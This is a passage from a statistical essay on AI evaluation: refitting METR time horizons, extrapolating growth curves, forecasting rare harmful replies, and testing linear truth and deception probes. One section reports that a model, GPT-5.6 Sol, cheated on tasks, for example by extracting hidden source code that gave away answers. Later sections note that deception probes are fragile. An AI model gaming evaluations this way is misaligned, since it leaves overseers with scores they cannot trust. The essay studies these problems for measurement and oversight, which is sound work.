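| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a survival curve) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The sixteen horizons range from about 5 to 12 hours, and the published one is the highest. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the geometric mean horizon by 32%, and applying SIMEX lowers it by 26%. The geometric means for the highest and lowest curves differ by only 12%, but the effect of the curve depends on the other choices. With all tasks and no correction, the common slope gives a horizon 30% below the standard fit, but after SIMEX it gives the highest horizon of the four curves.

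SIMEX also brings the curves' estimates closer together, to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours for the full set of tasks. This suggests that some of the disagreement between curves came from how they respond to noise. But all four estimates depend on the same guess about how noisy the task lengths are, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure of 7 hours. Local smoothing is missing from the table because its curve sometimes never fell to 50% when noise was added, a failure that should be reported along with the estimates.

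The table also shows why the share of analyses that support a conclusion shouldn't be treated as the probability that it is true, since the share depends on which analyses are included. Four of the sixteen horizons exceed 8 hours, which someone might read as a 25% chance that Opus 4.6 has a horizon longer than a working day. An evaluator who thinks SIMEX is too speculative would leave it out and get four out of eight. One who also sees no reason to exclude the public tasks would get four out of four. Adding two further choices, the family weighting and the inclusion of the shortest tasks, would produce 64 analyses. That would look far more thorough but add very little information, because METR reports that these choices change horizons by less than 10%.

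All the alternatives in the table lower the horizon, partly because the table omits some that would raise it. The standard method ignores the failed human attempts in the data. If an expert works on a task for six hours and gives up, the task probably takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times would also raise the measured task lengths, by about 25% according to METR. In the other direction, METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says the measured times are probably too long, because the people timed knew less about each task than a professional would in their own job. A full multiverse analysis would include all of these, and its range would probably extend above 12 hours.

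### Scoring attempts that cheat

An evaluator has to score the attempts before fitting any curve, and this choice can matter more than all the others combined. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on how the evaluators treated such attempts:

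| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the sixteen horizons for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 2.3. The two larger values far exceed the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

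Averaging these results would make no sense, because the treatments answer different questions. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task within the rules, which is what a user usually wants to know. It probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly on tasks that are hard for it. Discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

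METR believes that the amount of cheating can depend on the evaluation prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, as well as on the model. An evaluator would therefore learn much more from rerunning the affected tasks with clearer rules than from any refit of the existing results.

### How much the refits matter

METR defends its horizons by arguing that most reasonable alternative analyses give results within its confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. The intervals are wide. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit. If the interval for Opus 4.6 were proportionally similar, it would include even the lowest of the sixteen horizons.

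There is also good evidence that the tasks matter more. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new evaluation software in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new software may account for some of this, but the RE-Bench result shows that a handful of tasks can have a similar effect without any change of software.

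An alternative can still matter when its estimate stays inside the interval. The interval describes random variation in either direction, whereas most of the changes METR tried lower recent models' horizons. The changes also affect some models more than others. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed most of the others, so it could easily change a ranking, even though METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than individual horizons. The defence is also weaker for the older models whose horizons moved outside their intervals when Nguyen and Fithian refitted them.

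A recent model's 50% horizon is therefore good evidence only of its rough scale, not of the exact number of hours. One could reasonably report that Opus 4.6 completed about half of the suite's tasks at some length between 5 and 12 hours, with the actual range probably wider, but not conclude that it is better than a model with a 10-hour horizon. The page of current horizons now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

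Some critics instead dispute which quantity should be measured, and even a perfect curve wouldn't settle that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon measures performance on benchmark tasks and greatly overstates how long a task AI can complete in real research work, which is messier. He relies on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier tasks.

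New tasks can address both this objection and the shortage of long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of capability results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the tasks that call for judgement, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

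## Testing conclusions that reach beyond the measured range

Many of the conclusions people most want from evaluations are extrapolations, meaning claims about what happens outside the measured range. An evaluator whose longest task takes 30 hours may want to forecast when AI models will manage a month of work, and one who has sent a model 1,000 queries may want to know what would happen in a million. The sixteen analyses of Opus 4.6 showed that the choice of curve matters even inside the measured range, and it usually matters much more outside that range.

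### Two curves that agree for three years

Suppose an evaluator has three years of time horizons, and their logarithms lie close to a straight line. Now bend the line slightly, so that the two curves differ by

gap in doublings = 0.2 × (2u² − 1), where u = (years since the start − 1.5) / 1.5

Over the three years, u goes from −1 to 1 and the gap never exceeds 0.2 doublings, or about 15%. That would be hard to detect, since METR (2026) put the error bars on its horizons at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. Three years after the data end, u is 3 and the gap is 3.4 doublings, so the bent curve gives a horizon more than ten times as long. After another three years, the ratio is about 890.

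The most direct test is to hold out the latest results. With three years of data, the evaluator fits each curve to the first two years and checks its forecast for the third. Holding out results at random is a much weaker test, because a held-out result from the second year has neighbours on both sides, and any curve that fits those neighbours will predict it well. But holding out the third year only tests forecasts one year ahead. For longer forecasts, the evaluator should fit several types of curve, including one that levels off, and report the range of their forecasts.

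### Four growth shapes for time horizons

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared rival forms on METR's task results. METR works in two stages, first estimating a horizon for each AI model and then fitting a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. Moss put both stages into one Bayesian model, which starts from a prior distribution for every unknown and updates all of them together. The core is the same item response theory formula that evaluators use to predict benchmark scores, with θ for an AI model's ability and b for a task's difficulty. Two more equations bring in time:

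b = c + k ln(human time) + the task's own deviation

θ = f(release date) + the AI model's own deviation

Tasks of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty, and AI models released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss varied only the growth curve f. With a linear f, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic f lets the growth accelerate, a power law lets it accelerate or slow down, and a saturating f is an S-curve with a ceiling.

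All four fitted about equally well. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were 0.067, and their scores on a leave-one-out test differed by at most about 6 points. The forecasts were much further apart. Here are the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and 125 years, a threshold some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, with 95% intervals:

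| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The three rising curves differ by 10 months on the first date and 31 months on the second. One could reasonably report that, if ability keeps rising, the horizon will reach one month between March 2027 and May 2029, and that the data don't rule out a plateau before then. Reporting only the linear forecast would leave out the earlier dates and the possible plateau.

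The nearly equal scores are not very surprising, because a leave-one-out test usually hides one result at a time. The same AI model's other results still determine its ability, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction. Hiding every result from the newest AI models would test the growth curve much better. Leave-one-out scores can distinguish between competing forms when the data are relevant to the choice. Korenblit, a data science student who followed up Moss's post, used such a score to compare three distributions for the variation in human completion times, and the best distribution scored 67 and 122 points better than the other two.

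Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data gave almost no information about it. Comparing an estimate with its prior is a good way for anyone using a Bayesian method to catch a forecast that comes entirely from the prior.

A METR researcher objected that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period. The objection is reasonable, because a longer history limits how much a fitted curve can bend. But when Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores differed by at most about 3 points. With the older models included, the trend has a kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

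The intervals in the table are also too narrow. Moss points out that their calculation treats the human times as exact. It also assumes that difficulty keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of task length from 30 hours to 125 years. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect that relationship to hold for longer tasks. The 125-year forecasts therefore extrapolate over both time and task length, but the four growth shapes cover only the extrapolation over time. There is little evidence about long tasks even within the measured range. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. According to Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

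### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) think a plateau deserves more attention. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, after which the horizon should gain fewer minutes each month than the month before. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

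The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that this comparison is unfair. They calculated the errors on the same data they had fitted, and their curve has an extra parameter. They also fitted their curve by minimising the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimises the error in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, the fit depends mostly on the latest models, because their horizons are by far the longest.

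Another of their results shows how much the fitting rule matters. They built a second model in which capability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component. If both components grow exponentially, this model includes METR's curve as a special case, so it could not fit worse under the same rule. Yet its error was 2,875, higher than that curve's, presumably because they fitted it to success and failure on the tasks instead of to the horizons.

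METR's later estimates count against the first S-curve. They rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 about three months later, a larger gain in hours than in all previous years combined. This isn't decisive, since 12 hours was the highest of the sixteen estimates, and it doesn't test for a plateau that starts later. When both components follow S-curves, the two-part model agrees closely with METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish between them. By then the best models may exceed the 16 hours that METR's suite can measure reliably.

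In their better argument, which doesn't depend on the fit, Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved quickly and then slowed, and that training models to reason kept overall growth going. If so, the exponential will continue only if there are further breakthroughs of that size. They acknowledge that past horizons aren't enough to tell whether such breakthroughs will happen.

### Two meanings of "80% success"

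Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim depends on which tasks the 80% refers to. A typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, while a marginal 80% horizon is based on a random task of that length.

A model's marginal 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 80% of random tasks. This is shorter than its 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing an average one-hour task, which is 1.39 in log-odds. If half of all one-hour tasks are easier by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2, the model succeeds on 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. Its marginal 80% horizon must therefore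 be shorter than an hour. The two kinds of horizon are equal at 50%, because the corresponding success rates of 88% and 12% average to 50%.

In Moss's model the spread is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. The two definitions therefore give very different horizons:

| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest model at the time (probably Claude Opus 4.5) |
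|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| METR | about 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, marginal | 0.8 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss calls the gap between the definitions roughly an order of magnitude, but in these two cases it is more than twentyfold. METR's figures are 8 to 19 times the marginal figures.

The METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its logistic curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty. Moss accepted that describing METR's figures as typical horizons had been wrong, but doubted that they were marginal ones either. Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is the right one, but argued that a curve fitted without regard to differences in difficulty should still reflect them in its shape.

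Barry had built his own Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread in difficulty by including tasks whose lengths were only estimates. If someone guesses that a five-hour task takes one hour, it will look like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss agreed that smaller residuals would explain part of the difference, and had already expected the gap to shrink in a model that allowed for errors in human times.

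Barry's explanation seems likely, so 5 minutes is probably too short. Many of METR's tasks take between 5 and 40 minutes, so an evaluator could check this by taking the ones with measured human times and counting how often the AI model succeeds at each length. This would estimate the marginal success rate without assuming anything about how difficulty is distributed.

The definition also affects forecasts. If ability grows linearly, the average forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success is February 2029 under the typical definition and October 2030 under the marginal one. If growth is quadratic, the difference is 11 months.

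### Estimating horizons from other benchmarks

In February 2026, one forecaster tried to estimate the horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR had published either. The forecaster used ten benchmarks to place AI models on a common ability scale, then fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon from ability. The regression used only the eight models that METR had measured and that came out in 2025 after OpenAI's o3. It fitted the newest of them very well.

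The two new models, Codex and Opus 4.6, had few published scores and shared only one benchmark, on which Codex led by 65% to 63%. The analysis still estimated a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, which was rated the hardest benchmark. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did exceptionally well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding its scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. This put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had new results.

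The good fit to eight older models did not reveal this problem. Removing one benchmark at a time would have, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended so heavily on a single score. Regression has the same kind of problem when it predicts benchmark scores for models stronger than its source models. The forecaster distrusted the first result, partly because developers choose which scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's published figure was 12 hours, but defensible estimates go down to about 5, so the measurement is weak evidence of whether the guess was bad.

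*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard tasks are from which AI models solve them, then converts difficulty into human time, so that benchmarks without timed human attempts can contribute to a forecast. The resulting 50% horizon doubles about every six months. This is some evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to METR's tasks, but the conversion relies on difficulty being linear in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed with human time between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's suite.

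The conversion from a task's difficulty for AI models to the time it takes a person may differ between domains. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A visual task that takes a person one minute could therefore be as hard for an AI model as a software task that takes a person 40 to 100 minutes, and a conversion learned from software would greatly overestimate the visual task's human time.

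### Forecasting rare behaviour

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 queries, drawn at random from the queries that users will send, and sees no misbehaviour. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the misbehaviour rate p. The model could still misbehave about 3,000 times in a million queries. A smaller upper limit requires either a more informative measurement or an assumption about the queries that the evaluator didn't send.

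Wu and Hilton (2024) tested both approaches on cases where they could find the true answer, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ran three small language models on more than 4 billion random inputs each and picked outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each approach to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

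The best methods used importance sampling, which favors inputs that make the target output more likely, then gives them less weight to correct for picking them too often. An input picked 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The simplest extrapolation fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target output's score and the highest score, then used the curve to estimate how often the gap would be zero. It did barely better than guessing the same probability every time. A more elaborate extrapolation did better, but not as well as importance sampling.

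This favours searching for rare failures over extrapolating to them, but only where the search can succeed. Wu and Hilton point out that if a network scrambled its input like a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their experiments covered only single-word outputs and inputs made of independently drawn words or word fragments.

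### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a more informative measurement. A query that gets a refusal today may get harmful instructions one time in a thousand. They call this the query's elicitation probability, p. It can be calculated from the model's word probabilities if the evaluator is looking for one specific reply, or estimated by asking many times. The forecast then takes four steps:

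1. Convert each query's p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Rank the queries. For the tenth highest of 1,000, about 1 query in 100 scores at least as high.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of that fraction.
4. Extend the line to 1 in a million, or whatever fraction matches the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

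On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has p = 0.1% and the tenth worst has p = 0.01%, and the line goes through both:

| Fraction of queries at least this bad | −log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
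| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

The evaluator might never have seen a harmful reply but forecasts that the worst of a million queries would produce one about 5% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the fraction of scores above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough. Jones and colleagues expected this type by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but didn't test the other two for each forecast. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the top ten queries out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. If the scores followed a bell curve, for instance, the plotted line would keep getting steeper, and a straight extension would forecast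 too much risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results on up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 resampled ones when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful reply. The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

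| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was clearly better. It also underestimated the highest p in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and before a release underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The bell curve probably did badly because it was fitted mostly to scores from ordinary queries.

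An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The line was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so its errors in the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, because the test counted only one exact harmful sentence per topic.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. It counted any reply that contained a key term from the harmful instructions, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. Assuming that no new query would be worse than the worst one in the evaluation gave an error of 0.47. When p stayed below 50% during the evaluation but exceeded it among the new queries, the method predicted that it would 75% of the time.

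### When the tail assumption breaks

The line can describe only failures that share a cause with those near the top of the sample. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of these queries, and the other queries provide no evidence of them. A million queries would contain about ten. Importance sampling or a deliberate search might find the phrase, though Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss failures or turn up ones too rare to matter.

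They also assumed that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Attackers violate this assumption when they adapt their queries to the model's replies, and so do ordinary users when they find new uses for the model. A larger sample of old queries doesn't solve either problem.

How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. The tests went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues think reaching billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". That seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and in one of their experiments the forecasts overestimated the risk by more as the distance grew.

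An evaluator can run a small version of the test before relying on the line. With 1,000 queries, they can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest p among the other 900, and repeat this with different splits. This tests the method over one order of magnitude. If the forecasts are poor, the evaluator has no reason to trust the line at a million queries. Even if they are good, the evaluator still has no evidence about the other two orders of magnitude.

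## Refitting linear probes and circuits found from few examples

A direction in a language model's activations has thousands of adjustable numbers, compared with two for a logistic time-horizon curve, and researchers often fit one to a few hundred examples. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 4,096 activations at each layer and word position. In a space that large, a linear formula can perfectly separate almost any hundred examples, whatever their labels. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the model represents the labeled property, and even high accuracy on new examples leaves the direction quite uncertain.

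### Fitting a direction to labelled activations

To find a direction for truth, a researcher typically runs a model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and records one layer's activations at the end of each statement. Each statement then has a list of numbers, x, and a label, true or false.

The simplest fitting rule is the difference of means:

direction = average x of the true statements − average x of the false statements

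A new statement counts as true if its activations lie past the midpoint between the two averages. Logistic regression instead assumes that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

where w · x multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With y = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the fitting rule minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−y(w · x + b))) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

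The weights w are the direction, and the setting λ determines how heavily the rule penalises large weights.

### Two directions from the same four points

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a situation in which these rules disagree. In a small version with invented numbers, a layer has only two activations. Truth moves them by (2, 0) and falsehood by (−2, 0). Formal wording moves them by (1, 1) and informal wording by (−1, −1), whether or not the statement is true.

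| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. Logistic regression also uses the fact that the two activations rise and fall together within each row. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the effect of formality and leaves 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones. Without a penalty, the fitted direction approaches (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the difference of means. Both rules classify all four statements correctly.

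The better direction depends on its use. A true statement with extremely informal wording might have activations of (−1, −3), which logistic regression would classify correctly and the difference of means would classify as false. But the difference of means works better for making the model treat false statements as true. Adding (4, 0), a step along that direction, turns each false statement's activations into those of the true statement with the same wording. The equivalent step along logistic regression's direction, (2, −2), also changes false to true but makes the wording two units less formal.

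A probe's direction also depends on the settings and the sample. As λ grows, logistic regression's direction moves towards the difference of means, because the two classes are the same size. If three quarters of the true statements are formal and three quarters of the false ones are informal, the difference of means tilts 11 degrees towards formality.

### Searching without labels

Sometimes nobody knows the right labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search for this case. A researcher answers each question both "Yes" and "No", records the activations for both versions, and removes the average difference between them. The method then fits a linear formula that converts the activations into probabilities of being true, by minimising the average of

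(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. The idea was that a model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions but few other features would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly. For example, if p_yes is 1 and p_no is 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse holds for all other questions, both terms are zero throughout. The proof doesn't show that a linear formula can express such an assignment, or that fitting would find it, so they also ran experiments.

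In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The label-free method's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and from many of the 50 random starting points it instead perfectly separated prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". In another experiment, they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Two simpler label-free methods failed in the same ways, while logistic regression with labels worked well throughout. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the label-free methods find whichever feature is most prominent. They acknowledge that in the Alice experiment the method may only be detecting whether two words in the prompt match, which is also not knowledge.

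### Refitting and resampling

Labels rule out some of these errors but not all of them. A researcher who has fitted a direction can check it in four ways:

1. Fit it again with another rule and other penalties, and compare the directions as well as the accuracies.
2. Resample the training examples, refit, and see how far the direction moves.
3. Test it on new topics and new formats.
4. Change the activations along the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

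*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a related linear method classified statements best, and that the difference of means was reasonably accurate. We can learn little from these accuracies alone about whether the methods found similar directions, because probes with quite different directions can both be accurate, as the four-point example shows.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression to truth data from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at four penalty strengths. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed. Judging from their overlap figures, 23 of the top 30 features from the fit without a penalty were still in the top 30 under the mildest penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. A report on "the features this linear probe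 relies on" would therefore depend mostly on a setting that hardly affects training accuracy.

Resampling can also change the direction a lot. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1, and the true and false averages are 10 units apart. Two researchers each fit a difference of means to their own 50 true and 50 false statements. Their directions will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.38, yet each will classify about 99.9% of new statements correctly. Real activations don't vary so evenly, but the example shows that sampling alone can produce a low cosine similarity. Splitting one dataset in half and fitting a direction to each half gives a baseline for this effect.

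In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt was true. For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions among 3,584 activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Sampling error may also have lowered some of the values, though the directions for two similar trivia datasets still had a cosine above 0.7.

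Their transfer tests are better evidence that the directions depend on the task. Linear probes transferred fairly well between general-knowledge datasets but not to biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets gave substantially worse results on the seventh than training on the seventh alone. However, a linear probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than separate probes trained on each. So one direction can work nearly as well across these tasks as a separate direction for each, but fitting to a single task does not favor that shared direction.

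### New topics and new formats

In many truth datasets, truth correlates with another feature. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and mentions two places that often occur together. "The city of Paris is not in France" mentions the same two places but is false, so including negated statements helps separate the two features.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran this test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. From layer 4 onwards, linear probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers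 did not have this problem.

A researcher who tested only plain statements could have chosen layer 4 and reported a near-perfect truth direction. The choice of layer can also affect conclusions about how many dimensions truth needs. Earlier work at layer 12 found two, one of which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing dimension dominates before layer 12 and fades after it, so they regard the earlier result as describing one point in a transition across layers. For arithmetic, accurate directions appeared only in much later layers.

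Testing a linear probe on a new topic isn't enough if the prompt format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe for lies in a small Qwen model, trained on 12 facts from one of three subjects and tested on the other two. The probe scored perfectly whichever subject it was trained on. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would include honest answers within the fiction game and lies in reply to direct questions.

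Other recent work on deception raises similar doubts. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters reach an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are severely fragile when the data change, for example in style. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some that their developers call deception probes were effectively trained to detect lies. The comparison sensibly uses anti-factual personas, because a model playing a character can say something false without trying to deceive anyone.

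### Intervening on the direction

Even a direction that passes all these tests might have no effect on what the model does. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking LLaMA-2 models whether statements about the meanings of Spanish words were true, while adding or subtracting a direction learned from statements about cities. For false statements, they calculated

effect = (preference after the change − preference for false statements) / (preference for true statements − preference for false statements)

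where the preference is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. They used the same formula in reverse for true statements.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction had effects of 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones. The difference-of-means direction had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two directions were about equally accurate as classifiers, as expected from the four-point example. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means, so the advantage of the difference of means largely disappeared.

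A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a difference of means to text unrelated to facts, separating probable endings from improbable ones. This direction classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but it still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where probable text tends to be false, would be more informative.

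Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a direction produce its effect. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a truth direction with an AUROC of 0.98 from layer 20. They split the direction up with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a dictionary, which here had 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the truth direction, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each one. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though this was more than the two or three expected by chance.

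They then removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the direction | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

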